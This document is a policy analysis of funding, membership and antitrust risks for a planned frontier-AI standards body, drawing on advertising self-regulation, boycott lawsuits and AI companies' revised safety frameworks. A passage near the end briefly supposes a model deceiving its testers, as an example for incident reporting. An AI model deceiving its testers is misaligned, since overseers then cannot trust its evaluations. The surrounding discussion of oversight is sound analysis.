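No budget or fee scale for the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI had become public by early December. Hassabis's proposal and FINRA, which the planners took as their model, both rely on industry money. FINRA bases part of each firm's fee on its gross revenue, and it can suspend a firm that doesn't pay. A voluntary AI body could calculate fees the same way, but it could not impose the same penalty.

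### What an advertising-style levy would raise

OpenAI's annualised revenue (a recent month's sales projected over a year) was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (Fortune, December 2026). A levy on that sum would raise $17.5 million a year at Australia's original rate of 0.035%, or $50 million at the British rate of 0.1%. Even the lower amount, from one company in one year, is more than the AI Safety Fund started with.

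How much testing this would buy depends on the kind. Standard automated tests are cheap. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models through nine sets of tasks, more than 21,000 attempts in all, for about $40,000. Designing new tests, paying biologists and security specialists, and checking whether a company's safeguards can be broken cost far more. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that does all of this, had an annual budget of about £66 million in 2025, or nearly $90 million. Its American counterpart received only $10 million from Congress for 2024.

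At the British levy rate of 0.1%, OpenAI alone would cover more than half the cost of a body like the British institute. Covering the whole cost would take a combined revenue of about $90 billion among all the members, less than twice OpenAI's. At the original Australian rate of 0.035%, it would take about $257 billion. The British rate looks affordable for the industry and the Australian one looks too low, at least for a body that does its own testing. A body that only accredited auditors would need much less.

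Companies would argue about what counts as revenue. Reports in September put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion because they counted sales through partners in full, as Axios (October 2026) explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. At 0.1%, that accounting choice would change the levy by $20 million. Google's AI revenue would be harder to determine, since it sells AI partly as a feature of its search engine and office software.

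Advertising bodies charge a levy on advertising spending, which an agency can read off an invoice. The nearest equivalent for an AI company is spending on computing power. Cloud providers could add a levy to developers' bills, as agencies do to advertisers' bills. But the levy would miss developers with their own data centres, much as the British advertising levy misses advertisers who buy directly from a platform.

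### How a few payers can starve a body

An AI body could probably raise enough money in an ordinary year, but its funding would be at risk if it ruled against a company that supplied much of it.

Suppose three companies each pay $20 million a year to fund an AI safety body. The body tells one of them to delay a model, which would cost that company $200 million in lost sales. The company refuses and stops paying. The body must now cut its budget by a third or ask the other two for $30 million each. If one of them thinks membership is worth no more than $25 million, it leaves too, and the last member faces the full $60 million bill. The body then closes because of one ruling, although two of its three members did not object to it.

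The company may be able to put pressure on the body without leaving it. If members approve the budget every year, the company can vote to freeze it while the number of models to test doubles. Paul Toose made a similar complaint about Australian advertisers in the 1990s. Staff who know that next year's budget depends on three people may also soften a ruling without being asked.

Advertising bodies guard against this by having many small payers and a fixed rate. A European standard for advertising bodies, which the Advertising Standards Bureau reprints, calls for a funding method that no single company or sector can put at risk. The planned authority, with three founding members, could not meet this standard. Even a rule that no company may supply more than 20% of the budget would require at least five payers. A levy proportional to revenue would make the problem worse, because the company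 with the most sales would also have the most power over the budget.

Paying an oversight body in advance helps limit the funder's influence over it. Meta put money for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post, into a trust from which it can't withdraw the money. *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that Meta has now agreed to add enough to last through 2028. Meta can't punish the board for a ruling by taking back what it has already paid, but it can decline to add more, so it regains influence as the money runs down.

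A permanent endowment would remove that influence. To spend $60 million a year from investments that yield 4% after inflation, a body would need $1.5 billion. The largest AI companies could raise that much together, but they would be giving up their main hold over the body before it had made any decisions. Requiring members to give two years' notice before they stop paying would cost them much less. In the example, the body would have two years to replace the $20 million, and a company angry about one delayed model would have to keep paying long after the delay had ended.

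Business customers could also fund the body through a levy that developers add to their bills. At 0.1%, a bank that spent $1 million on AI would pay an extra $1,000, and the money would come from thousands of companies with no particular interest in any one ruling. This option is the closest to the advertising levy, but the collectors would have different incentives. A media agency has little reason to stop collecting when the Authority rules against a poster, while an AI developer would be collecting money for the body that judges its own models.

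## Members that defy rulings, change their promises or leave

An advertising body with a steady income still needs companies to accept its rulings against them. In late 2025 the phone companies AT&T and T-Mobile, two of the most frequent users of America's National Advertising Division, stopped accepting such rulings.

### AT&T advertises its rival's record

On 23 October 2025 AT&T launched a television campaign in which the actor Luke Wilson accused T-Mobile of breaking its promises. A mock newspaper on screen carried the headline "T-Mobile Most Challenged for Deceptive Ads". AT&T said in its press release that the industry's watchdog had asked T-Mobile to correct its claims 16 times in four years.

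The next day the Division told AT&T to stop the campaign by that evening. Companies that take part in its cases agree not to use the decisions in their promotion, and BBB National Programs (2025) said the whole system depends on participants keeping such agreements. A company will hand over its test data and accept an unfavourable ruling more readily if it knows that a rival can't use the ruling in its advertising.

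AT&T sued BBB National Programs within a week. In its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), AT&T argued that the commercial never mentioned the Division or any decision, and that it had never signed a contract binding it to the Division's rules. It added that even if taking part in a case did bind a company, the duty covered only that case, and AT&T had not been a party to several of the 16 cases. It also argued that a court order against accurate statements about public rulings would violate the right to free speech. AT&T also had a practical reason to sue, because several television networks had paused the commercial after the Division's announcement.

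T-Mobile refused to take part in the network capacity case because it did not want to share confidential information when AT&T, which had started the case, denied that the rules applied to AT&T itself, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AT&T Drops Ad Watchdog Suit* (2025).

On 18 December a lawyer for BBB National Programs withdrew the letter to AT&T "in all respects". Keys reports in *BBB National Programs retracts challenge of AT&T ad spot* that the organisation had come to accept that the commercial relied on public information and that its rules did not stop networks from airing it. AT&T dropped the lawsuit the next day. A T-Mobile spokesperson called the outcome "sad for our industry" and accused AT&T of threatening to bury a small non-profit in litigation. T-Mobile was hardly neutral, but within eight weeks the Division had abandoned a position it had publicly linked to the integrity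 of the system.

Because the case ended early, no American court has decided whether taking part in the Division's cases binds a company to its rules afterwards. South African judges treated Bliss Brands' participation as consent, but Bliss had taken part in the case it was disputing.

AT&T's figure of 16 was probably accurate, but it was a poor measure of honesty because it depends on how often rivals complain, and the large phone and internet companies frequently complain about one another. The Division had ruled against some of AT&T's own claims in two cases that September.

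An AI safety body that judged its members would soon face the same dispute. Frontier AI companies compete partly on trust, so if the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI found one company's tests inadequate, its rivals would want to tell customers such as banks and hospitals. A ban on using rulings in this way would make members more willing to share evidence, but customers would hear less about a difference that matters to them. The body could publish its rulings in full and forbid members only from using them in promotion. It should put that rule in a contract that each company signs on joining and that still applies after it leaves. The Division is open to any advertiser and treats participation as consent, but a body with a dozen members could easily get each one to sign.

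### Promising to comply and changing little

AT&T also argued that the Division could not make T-Mobile stop. The repeated rulings on T-Mobile's claims of 20% savings are some evidence for this. In November 2022 the Division found no support for a broad claim that families would save 20% compared with AT&T and Verizon. It ruled against similar claims in November 2024, January 2025 and May 2025.

Verizon had brought the case decided in May. T-Mobile lost its appeal and said it disagreed but would comply. Verizon complained that the revised advertisements conveyed the same message, the appeal board agreed in October, and T-Mobile again promised to comply. It then advertised savings of "up to 20%", with a line about benefits that its rivals left out. Verizon called the changes cosmetic, according to BBB National Programs, and after another review the board found against T-Mobile in January 2026.

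During that review, T-Mobile argued that it had made substantial changes in good faith and had already stopped running several of the advertisements. The plans and the wording did differ from case to case. But an advertiser can also use such differences to gain time, because each small revision raises a new question that the board considers only after a rival complains. If a claim earns a company $5 million a month, and each round of complaint, reply and ruling takes four months, the company earns $60 million over three rounds.

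### The phone companies go to court

In early February 2026 Verizon sued T-Mobile in a federal court in Manhattan. Fierce Network's *Verizon sues T-Mobile, alleging false advertising* describes the target of the suit as T-Mobile's new slogan, "Save Over $1,000". Verizon asked for triple damages under the Lanham Act, according to Claims Journal (2026).

The judge blocked the campaign on 30 March. The ruling, summarised in *Court enjoins T-Mobile’s “Save over $1000” campaign for comparing apples to oranges* (2026), found that T-Mobile had compared its own promotional price with Verizon's ordinary price. T-Mobile had also added the cost of streaming services to Verizon's side without crediting Verizon for the extra services in its bundles, and had included a satellite service that few Verizon customers buy. T-Mobile's online calculator showed a saving of $1,404 a year. After correcting for these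 differences, the judge put it at $228.84.

The Division had already objected to including the cost of extras in a price comparison. A judge stopped the new version in less than two months, while the Division and its appeal board had spent most of a year on the old one. Speed and low cost are the usual reasons for choosing self-regulation, but here the court was faster and Verizon could afford the lawyers. An injunction is also binding, unlike a recommendation from the Division.

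In August AT&T also sued the cable company Charter over its "fiber-powered" internet and T-Mobile over its advertising (Neenan (2026), in *AT&T Sues Charter for 'Fiber-Powered Internet' Ads*). T-Mobile countersued in September, accusing AT&T of the same practices. That month Verizon and T-Mobile agreed to drop their New York case without a final judgment (Neenan (2026), in *T-Mobile Countersuing AT&T for False Ads*).

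None of these companies left the Division for good, however. By March T-Mobile had taken part in another case brought by AT&T, about T-Mobile's satellite service, and lost the appeal (Broadband Breakfast, *Judge Grants Verizon Request to Block T-Mobile Ads Targeting Switchers*). In April it challenged Verizon's price disclosures before the Division and lost that case too (BBB National Programs, 2026, *In Fast-Track SWIFT Challenge, National Advertising Division Finds Verizon Wireless Pricing Disclosures*). In the autumn the Division found support for most of the claims Charter had challenged in T-Mobile's fibre advertising, but objected to a line urging customers to "break free" from cable contracts. T-Mobile said it would comply (Keys, 2026, *NAD sides against T-Mobile on "break free" claims after Charter complains*).

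The phone companies now seem to use the Division for narrow claims and the courts for the campaigns that matter most to them. That leaves the Division with a smaller role, but consumers still have some protection because a rival can sue. The rivals of a careless AI developer could perhaps sue over a false safety claim in its advertising, but not merely because it had skipped a test.

### How one departure can end a body

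Whether a body survives a member's departure depends on how many other members each remaining company needs in order to stay. A company may need others because it loses customers by following safety rules that competitors ignore, or because a body with few members has little credibility.

Suppose six companies belong to a body, and each will stay as long as enough others do. One company needs at least one other member, and the rest need two, three, four, five and five. All six stay at first, since each has five fellow members. Then one of the two that need five others leaves for an unrelated reason, such as a change of chief executive. The table compares this body with another whose companies need one, two, two, two, five and five others.

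| What happens | Companies need 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5 others | Companies need 1, 2, 2, 2, 5 and 5 others |
|---|---|---|
| One company that needs five leaves | Five remain, with four others each | Five remain, with four others each |
| The other company that needs five leaves | Four remain, with three others each | Four remain, with three others each |
| The company that needs four leaves | Three remain, with two others each | Nobody needs four, so the body is stable |
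| The company that needs three leaves | Two remain, with one other each | Four remain |
| The company that needs two leaves | One remains, alone | Four remain |
| The company that needs one leaves | The body has ended | Four remain |

The outcome for the body on the left is the same whichever member leaves first, but for the body on the right it varies slightly. If a company that needs only two others leaves first, both companies that need five others follow it, and three members remain instead of four.

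Before the departure, outsiders can't tell the two bodies apart, because each has six satisfied members. Companies rarely announce how many other members they need in order to stay, and may not know until somebody leaves. They are more likely to need few others when membership brings something that doesn't depend on rivals, such as business from customers who insist on an independent audit. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have very little room for departures, because it would start with three companies. If each needed both of the others, any departure would end it.

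Real departures are harder to explain, because companies that leave for the same outside reason look just like companies that leave because others did. The shrinking of the Network Advertising Initiative in the early 2000s resembles the body on the left, but the dot-com crash and the Federal Trade Commission's fading interest affected all its members at once.

The example also gives every member equal weight. A body of AI companies would probably survive losing its smallest developer more easily than losing OpenAI, even though either loss would leave the same number of members.

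### Departures from the Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI has lost members without collapsing. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced it in 2016, and it brings companies together with charities and universities to discuss good practice. Baidu, the first Chinese company to join, left in 2020 and cited the cost of membership. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned the same year because it had not seen the Partnership change how its member companies behaved.

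The Partnership doesn't rule against companies, which gives them little cause to leave but gives campaigners a reason to go. Access Now's departure did not affect any company's competitive position, so no company had to follow it, but the Partnership lost a critic whose presence had helped make it credible.

### Rewriting the promise

A frontier AI company that finds a safety promise too burdensome seldom has to leave an industry body to escape it, because the company wrote the promise and can rewrite it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all revised their safety frameworks so that what they do depends partly on what their rivals do.

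OpenAI changed its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 to say that it may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to confirm first that the risks have changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, to check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model of "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Its earlier limit was "medium" risk.

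The reasoning is that a second dangerous model adds little danger if anyone can already use the first. This is most convincing when the two models are equally capable, cheap and easy to obtain, and less so if the rival's model has few users. But if several companies adopt this reasoning, each can relax its safeguards until they are only slightly better than those of the least careful developer, and each can truthfully report that its own change made little difference.

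OpenAI would itself judge whether each of the four conditions was met. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic objected that the safeguards required for "High" capability were too vague for anyone to know how much assurance would be enough.

Since its February 2025 revision, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has presented some measures as recommendations for the whole industry. Google argues that these measures protect society only if all relevant developers do something similar, and whether Google adopts them may depend on whether others do.

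Anthropic's change attracted the most attention because its promise had seemed the firmest. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed it to pause the development and deployment of more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place first. A footnote made an exception, at first only for an extreme emergency. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. On 24 February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause.

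The company gave several reasons. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) added that its test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. By the time a long laboratory trial ended, more powerful models were available. The company also said that governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped, and that no company could put some security measures in place alone, since the research institute RAND had described its highest standard as "currently not possible".

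*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, mentions another reason. A company that must pause when its model crosses a line has an incentive not to say that the model has crossed it.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added a risk report every three to six months and a public roadmap of safety goals. The risk report covers some models used only inside the company and gives Anthropic's reasons for going ahead. Anthropic grades its own progress on the roadmap and doesn't treat the goals as binding. It met one goal, an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). It keeps a public archive of goals it has completed or substantially changed, so outsiders can at least compare the old wording with the new.

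### A promise with the rivals written in

Most companies don't disclose how many others they need to join them. An appendix on competitors in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) comes close to giving the company's number. The appendix covers "highly capable" models, which could automate or greatly speed up the work of large research teams in fields that affect international security.

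If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until it can too. In the six-company example, Anthropic would be one of the companies that need five others.

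Neither of these promises covers the most likely situation, in which several companies are roughly level and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it does not promise to.

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic also changed the order of the steps. It used to start with strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals did not match them. Now it starts with weaker ones and will add more if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. Companies know little about each other's safeguards, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. When it is unsure what its rivals are doing, it now has no duty to strengthen its safeguards, whereas the old policy gave it no ground for relaxing them.

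An AI safety body could help here, even if it never punished anyone, by inspecting every member's safeguards and confirming to the others that they were in place. That could supply the strong evidence that Anthropic asks for in its appendix. Several companies with conditional promises might then hold one another to a standard that none would keep alone. But one developer outside the body, in China for example, would be enough to release Anthropic from its promise to match the others.

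### What the critics reply

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some now regard safety commitments from any AI company as worthless. He asks why anyone else would make such a promise if Anthropic couldn't keep it. The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed the company's own limits.

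Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more favourable. They thought Anthropic would probably never have paused, and the exception had always made the promise conditional. In their view, the company could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. They considered the last option the most honest. But they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitment without the new reports, and that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework".

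Their strongest objection is that if, as Anthropic itself reasons, no company can be careful alone, Anthropic should push much harder for a law that binds everyone. Anthropic has since tried to shape such a law, with mixed reviews. After its own draft bill leaked, Mowshowitz (2026) judged in October, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, that the bill was not clearly better than no bill because it would have overridden so much state law.

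The speed of revision is a separate problem. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Many of the changes were clarifications, and one gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body within the company's governance, power to approve outside reviewers. Another narrowed staff access to fully unredacted risk reports from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people. The policy requires Anthropic to publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so outsiders may have no time to object.

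An industry body could slow this down without telling any company what to promise. It could require members to give, say, 90 days' notice before weakening a framework, and to explain the change to the other members. With that notice, a rival could argue against the change, or offer to keep its own safeguards if the company did the same.

State law already limits some revisions, since California can penalise a developer that doesn't follow its published framework. Companies have begun to write separate compliance documents. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how it meets Californian and European rules, and described its Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. Separate documents are convenient for lawyers, but they may also let a company weaken its more ambitious promises without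 changing the document that regulators are most likely to check.

### Anthropic's pause of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, nine months after it dropped its commitment to pause, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. The aim was to let safety and security measures keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Its chief executive explained the decision in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that also proposes principles for legislation.

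The pause weakens the view that Anthropic would never have kept its old promise, and it shows that a company can be cautious without being required to be. But it applies only to general release, while the promise in the 2023 policy also covered development. It also depends on Anthropic's judgement, so competitors can't rely on it when planning their own releases as they could on a rule with a penalty.

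It will also test the argument that Anthropic made in February. If rivals keep releasing models and take Anthropic's customers, the company will have evidence that caution by one developer is too expensive. If Anthropic keeps most of its customers, all three companies will find it harder to justify a clause that lets them relax because another developer did.

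## How competition law can end or protect an industry body

Anthropic alone decided on its November pause, so it ran little risk under competition law. A company may delay its own products for almost any reason. If Anthropic had agreed the pause with OpenAI and Google, customers or the government could have sued all three.

### Why rules agreed between rivals are suspect

Under competition law, rivals are supposed to decide separately what to sell, when and at what price. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so courts don't apply the words literally. They treat a few kinds of agreement, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal *per se*, whatever the companies' reasons. They judge most others under the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against any benefits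 to it.

An industry code usually falls under the rule of reason, but a single clause can create a competition law risk. If shampoo makers agree not to claim falsely that their products regrow hair, they give up only what the law already forbids. If they also agree to run no more than one campaign a year, each saves money because its rivals can't outspend it, and customers hear about fewer offers.

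A second danger is that enforcing a code may amount to a group boycott, an agreement among companies to refuse to deal with another company or to deal with it only on certain terms. In the 1930s American dress designers formed the Fashion Originators' Guild to fight copying, and its members refused to supply shops that sold copies. The Guild sent inspectors into shops, held hearings, heard appeals and fined members that broke its rules. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against it, partly because it had set itself up as an "extra-governmental agency". The Guild argued that copying was itself unlawful, but this did not change the outcome. An advertising standards body looks uncomfortably similar when it relies on media companies to refuse ads that break its code.

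Courts have since become more lenient. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that a buying cooperative did not automatically break the law by expelling an office supplier. The supplier would have to show that the cooperative had market power or controlled something the supplier needed to compete. As in South Africa, a refusal is therefore easier to defend if the outsider has other ways to sell.

A body can be ruined by a case that it would probably win. A private plaintiff who wins an American antitrust case receives three times its loss, plus legal fees, and can collect the whole sum from any one defendant. A defendant who wins usually still has to pay its own lawyers. Suppose a body with a budget of $1 million a year faces a claim for $100 million, has a 5% chance of losing, and would spend $4 million on its defence. Its expected cost is

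5% × (3 × $100 million) + $4 million = $19 million

or nineteen years' budget.

### The Global Alliance for Responsible Media

The World Federation of Advertisers launched the Alliance in June 2019, three months after a gunman in Christchurch livestreamed his attack on two mosques on Facebook. Advertisers did not want to pay for such material, but each platform defined harmful content in its own way, so the platforms were hard to compare. The Alliance wrote shared definitions for about a dozen categories, including terrorism and hate speech. For each category, it specified which content should carry no advertising and graded the rest by risk. Members decided for themselves where to advertise.

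Many large advertisers left Twitter, now X, after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. On 6 August 2024 X sued the Federation and several of its members in a federal court in Texas. It alleged that the Alliance had organised a boycott to make Twitter follow the Alliance's standards, and that at least 18 members had stopped buying advertisements within weeks of the takeover. MediaPost's *WFA, X Settle GARM Suit* notes that X had rejoined the Alliance only a month before suing.

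X had some evidence from emails that a House of Representatives committee published in July 2024, in which the Alliance's head appeared to take credit for Twitter's fall in revenue. But the advertisers also had their own reasons to leave a platform that had just dismissed many of its moderators, and companies can react the same way to the same news without having agreed to do so.

The Federation discontinued the Alliance three days after X sued, before any court had weighed this evidence. The Federation said the allegations had drained the resources and finances of a small non-profit initiative. The Alliance reportedly had two full-time staff.

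Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the suit on 26 March 2026, almost twenty months later. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform* (2026), X had not shown that an antitrust violation had harmed it, even if it had lost revenue or cut its prices. Boyle reasoned that even a group boycott would not have been enough on the facts X alleged. X did not claim that the advertisers meant to help one of its rivals, or that they had tried to stop other companies from advertising on X.

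The Federation had won in court, but X appealed, and in late July 2026 the Federation settled. It promised not to "form or restart" the Alliance or a similar initiative, which no judge had ordered, according to MLex's *World Federation of Advertisers settles X Corp.'s US group advertiser boycott case* (2026). The other terms are secret, so X may have given something in return. The settlement did not obviously cover the advertisers that X had also sued, and X's appeal brief against them was due on 5 August.

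Closing the Alliance in 2024 did not free the Federation from the lawsuit, which continued for nearly two more years. The Federation's members had little reason to support it, since each risked triple damages itself. X dropped Unilever from the case in October 2024 after the two companies reached an agreement.

X's theory also appeared outside the courtroom, in a merger condition. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission let the advertising group Omnicom buy its rival Interpublic on condition that Omnicom would not agree with others to withhold advertising from publishers because of their political views.

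### The broadcasters' television code

Unlike the Alliance, which closed before anyone had ruled on its conduct, the American broadcasters' code ended after a judge had found one of its rules illegal. The National Association of Broadcasters had run the code since 1952, and stations that followed it could display a seal. The code covered programmes as well as advertising. It limited advertisements and other non-programme material to nine and a half minutes per prime-time hour on network stations, and restricted how many commercials could run in a row. It also barred most advertisers from promoting two separate products in a commercial shorter than a minute.

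The Justice Department sued in June 1979, arguing that the rules restricted the supply of commercial time and so raised its price, though viewers presumably liked having fewer interruptions. The two-product rule was the easiest to challenge, because it made a company buy two commercials when it could have mentioned both its soap and its toothpaste in one 30-second commercial.

In March 1982 Judge Harold Greene held the two-product rule illegal per se and left the limits on advertising time to be decided at trial. The Association suspended its advertising rules and settled the case later that year by agreeing to give them up. Early in 1983 it abandoned the rest of the code, including the programme standards that the Justice Department had not challenged.

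When the code ended, the public lost the benefit of its limits on advertising during children's programmes, and no law replaced those limits until Congress passed the Children's Television Act in 1990.

Congress also gave the television industry a narrow antitrust exemption that year. For three years, companies could meet and agree on voluntary guidelines about violence, as long as the agreement did not lead to a boycott. The three main networks published joint standards in December 1992, which critics considered too weak. An exemption lets companies agree on standards without antitrust risk, but it doesn't give them a reason to make those standards strict.

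### The subscribers' suit

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to coordinate on slowing development so that safety work could keep up. He wrote that the American government need not take part in the talks but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis replied in agreement that day. Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but did not think OpenAI had to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work.

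Six days after the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* allege that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, and that this makes a subscription worth less than it would be under competition. They ask for triple damages and an injunction.

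The complaint describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*), and contains no leaked documents. It treats Amodei's essay as the offer and the other leaders' replies as the acceptance. As confirmation, the plaintiffs cite Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, who said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. They also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

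The plaintiffs accept that any one company may slow down, and that all four may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. They object that the companies made one collective decision instead of four separate ones. The complaint doesn't allege that the safety concerns are false.

The case has obvious weaknesses. Approving of an idea on social media is not clearly a commitment to carry it out, and Lehane's weeks of joint work could have concerned testing standards rather than the pace of development. The plaintiffs also have to show a loss, which is difficult when they sued within a week. If they won, however, the damages could be large. If 40 million subscribers had each received $1 a month less in value for six months, they would have lost $240 million, and the companies would owe triple that, $720 million.

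The complaint treats Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were coordinating, and their decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. A court may not accept this argument, because American law protects requests to the government, even joint ones. But a cautious lawyer could advise the next chief executive not to raise the question of a waiver in public.

The court had apparently made no major ruling by early December. Anthropic announced its pause alone, which supports the view that each developer makes its own decisions. But if OpenAI and Google paused soon afterwards, the plaintiffs would surely cite the September statements as evidence that the three had decided together.

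The defendants can afford this lawsuit more easily than the Federation could afford X's. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI might not be able to afford a similar one, because it would be small and new and would not have its members' money. Before it opens, its founders could agree to pay its legal costs, including for disputes that begin after a member has left.

### For and against a waiver

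Amodei and Altman may disagree less than they appear to, because they were talking about different activities. Companies can already do much joint safety work legally, and Miller, a lawyer at V&E, sees more room for it in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* than the argument over a waiver suggests. But an agreement on how fast to develop models is much harder to defend without a new law.

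Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that uncertainty alone deters companies. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public, possibly because they feared how regulators would view access to unreleased ones. Felstead's proposals build on two existing laws:

- The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees the rule of reason to qualifying joint research and limits plaintiffs to their actual losses. It doesn't protect agreements that restrict output, so Felstead would add an exception for restrictions that demonstrably reduce a specific risk, subject to time limits and review.
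- The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies that exchange information about cyber threats. Congress could extend this to other dangers from frontier models. The exemption is only as reliable as Congress, which let the Act lapse for several weeks in autumn 2025.

The most common view among the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was that companies need guidance from the antitrust agencies but not an exemption from antitrust law. One warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another feared that if regulators began to weigh safety against competition, companies would soon ask them to weigh other social goals too. A third preferred direct regulation of AI, arguing that the major developers had shown that safety did not drive their decisions.

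The history the first expert mentions includes a close parallel to AI testing. In the 1970s a company called Hydrolevel sold a device that cut off the fuel when a boiler ran low on water. An executive of the dominant manufacturer helped write the boiler safety code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. He and the chairman of the responsible subcommittee arranged a letter suggesting that devices like Hydrolevel's were unsafe, and the manufacturer's salesmen used the letter against Hydrolevel. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the Society liable, although it was a non-profit that had gained nothing from the scheme.

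Politicians have been harsher than the experts about AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, gave his personal opinion that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and antitrust exemptions together (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Senator Josh Hawley ruled out any exemption for such powerful companies. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. By October the administration was describing it as an attempt to shield the leading companies from competition (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

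This is awkward for Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, since the White House reportedly told them to agree on standards among themselves. Such encouragement gives little protection from antitrust law. In 1940, when oil companies that had supported prices by buying up surplus petrol argued that federal officials had known and approved, the Supreme Court said that tacit approval by officials would not have made the scheme legal. Omeed Assefi, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in April that his staff discuss information-sharing among AI companies "every single day", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*.

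The narrowest proposal in Congress, from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, concerns sharing information about threats. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had at one point secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill. Congress was still weighing additions to that bill on 3 December, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (December 2026). It was unclear whether the exemption was still among them, and none had become law.

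Most of the Chamber's experts preferred guidance, but it doesn't protect small bodies from the cost of private lawsuits. The Justice Department can tell companies in a business review letter that it doesn't intend to challenge a plan, but a private company or a subscriber can still sue. X was a private plaintiff, so guidance might have strengthened the Alliance's defence but wouldn't have spared it the legal costs.

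A law like the research Act would help more. In the earlier example, limiting the plaintiff to actual losses cuts the body's expected cost from $19 million to $9 million. The Act also lets a court make a plaintiff who brought a frivolous claim pay the defendant's legal fees. A body with a budget of $1 million still could not afford the $9 million, but its members might cover it. Such a law seems a better compromise than a full exemption, because people harmed by an agreement could still recover their losses.

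### Cooperation sorted by legal risk

*Sharing incident reports* is the least risky of the main kinds of cooperation under antitrust law. The antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of cybersecurity information were unlikely to cause problems, and the 2015 Act went further. An incident in which a model deceived its testers might fall outside both. A report on it should explain what the model did and how the developer fixed it, but leave out prices, release dates and plans for buying computing power, which a rival could use to decide how hard to compete. An independent office could remove such details before passing the report on.

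*Common tests* are also fairly safe if each company remains free to decide what to do with the results. The danger is that a company's rivals may write or interpret the test, as happened to Hydrolevel. A 2004 law extends the research Act's protection to standards bodies that are open to interested parties, balance their interests and hear appeals, but it doesn't protect the companies that take part. The planned authority would have trouble meeting those conditions without outside members, because its three founders are competitors who would write the benchmarks for everyone else. Companies could also give unreleased models to an independent tester instead of to one another, so that rivals didn't learn what was coming.

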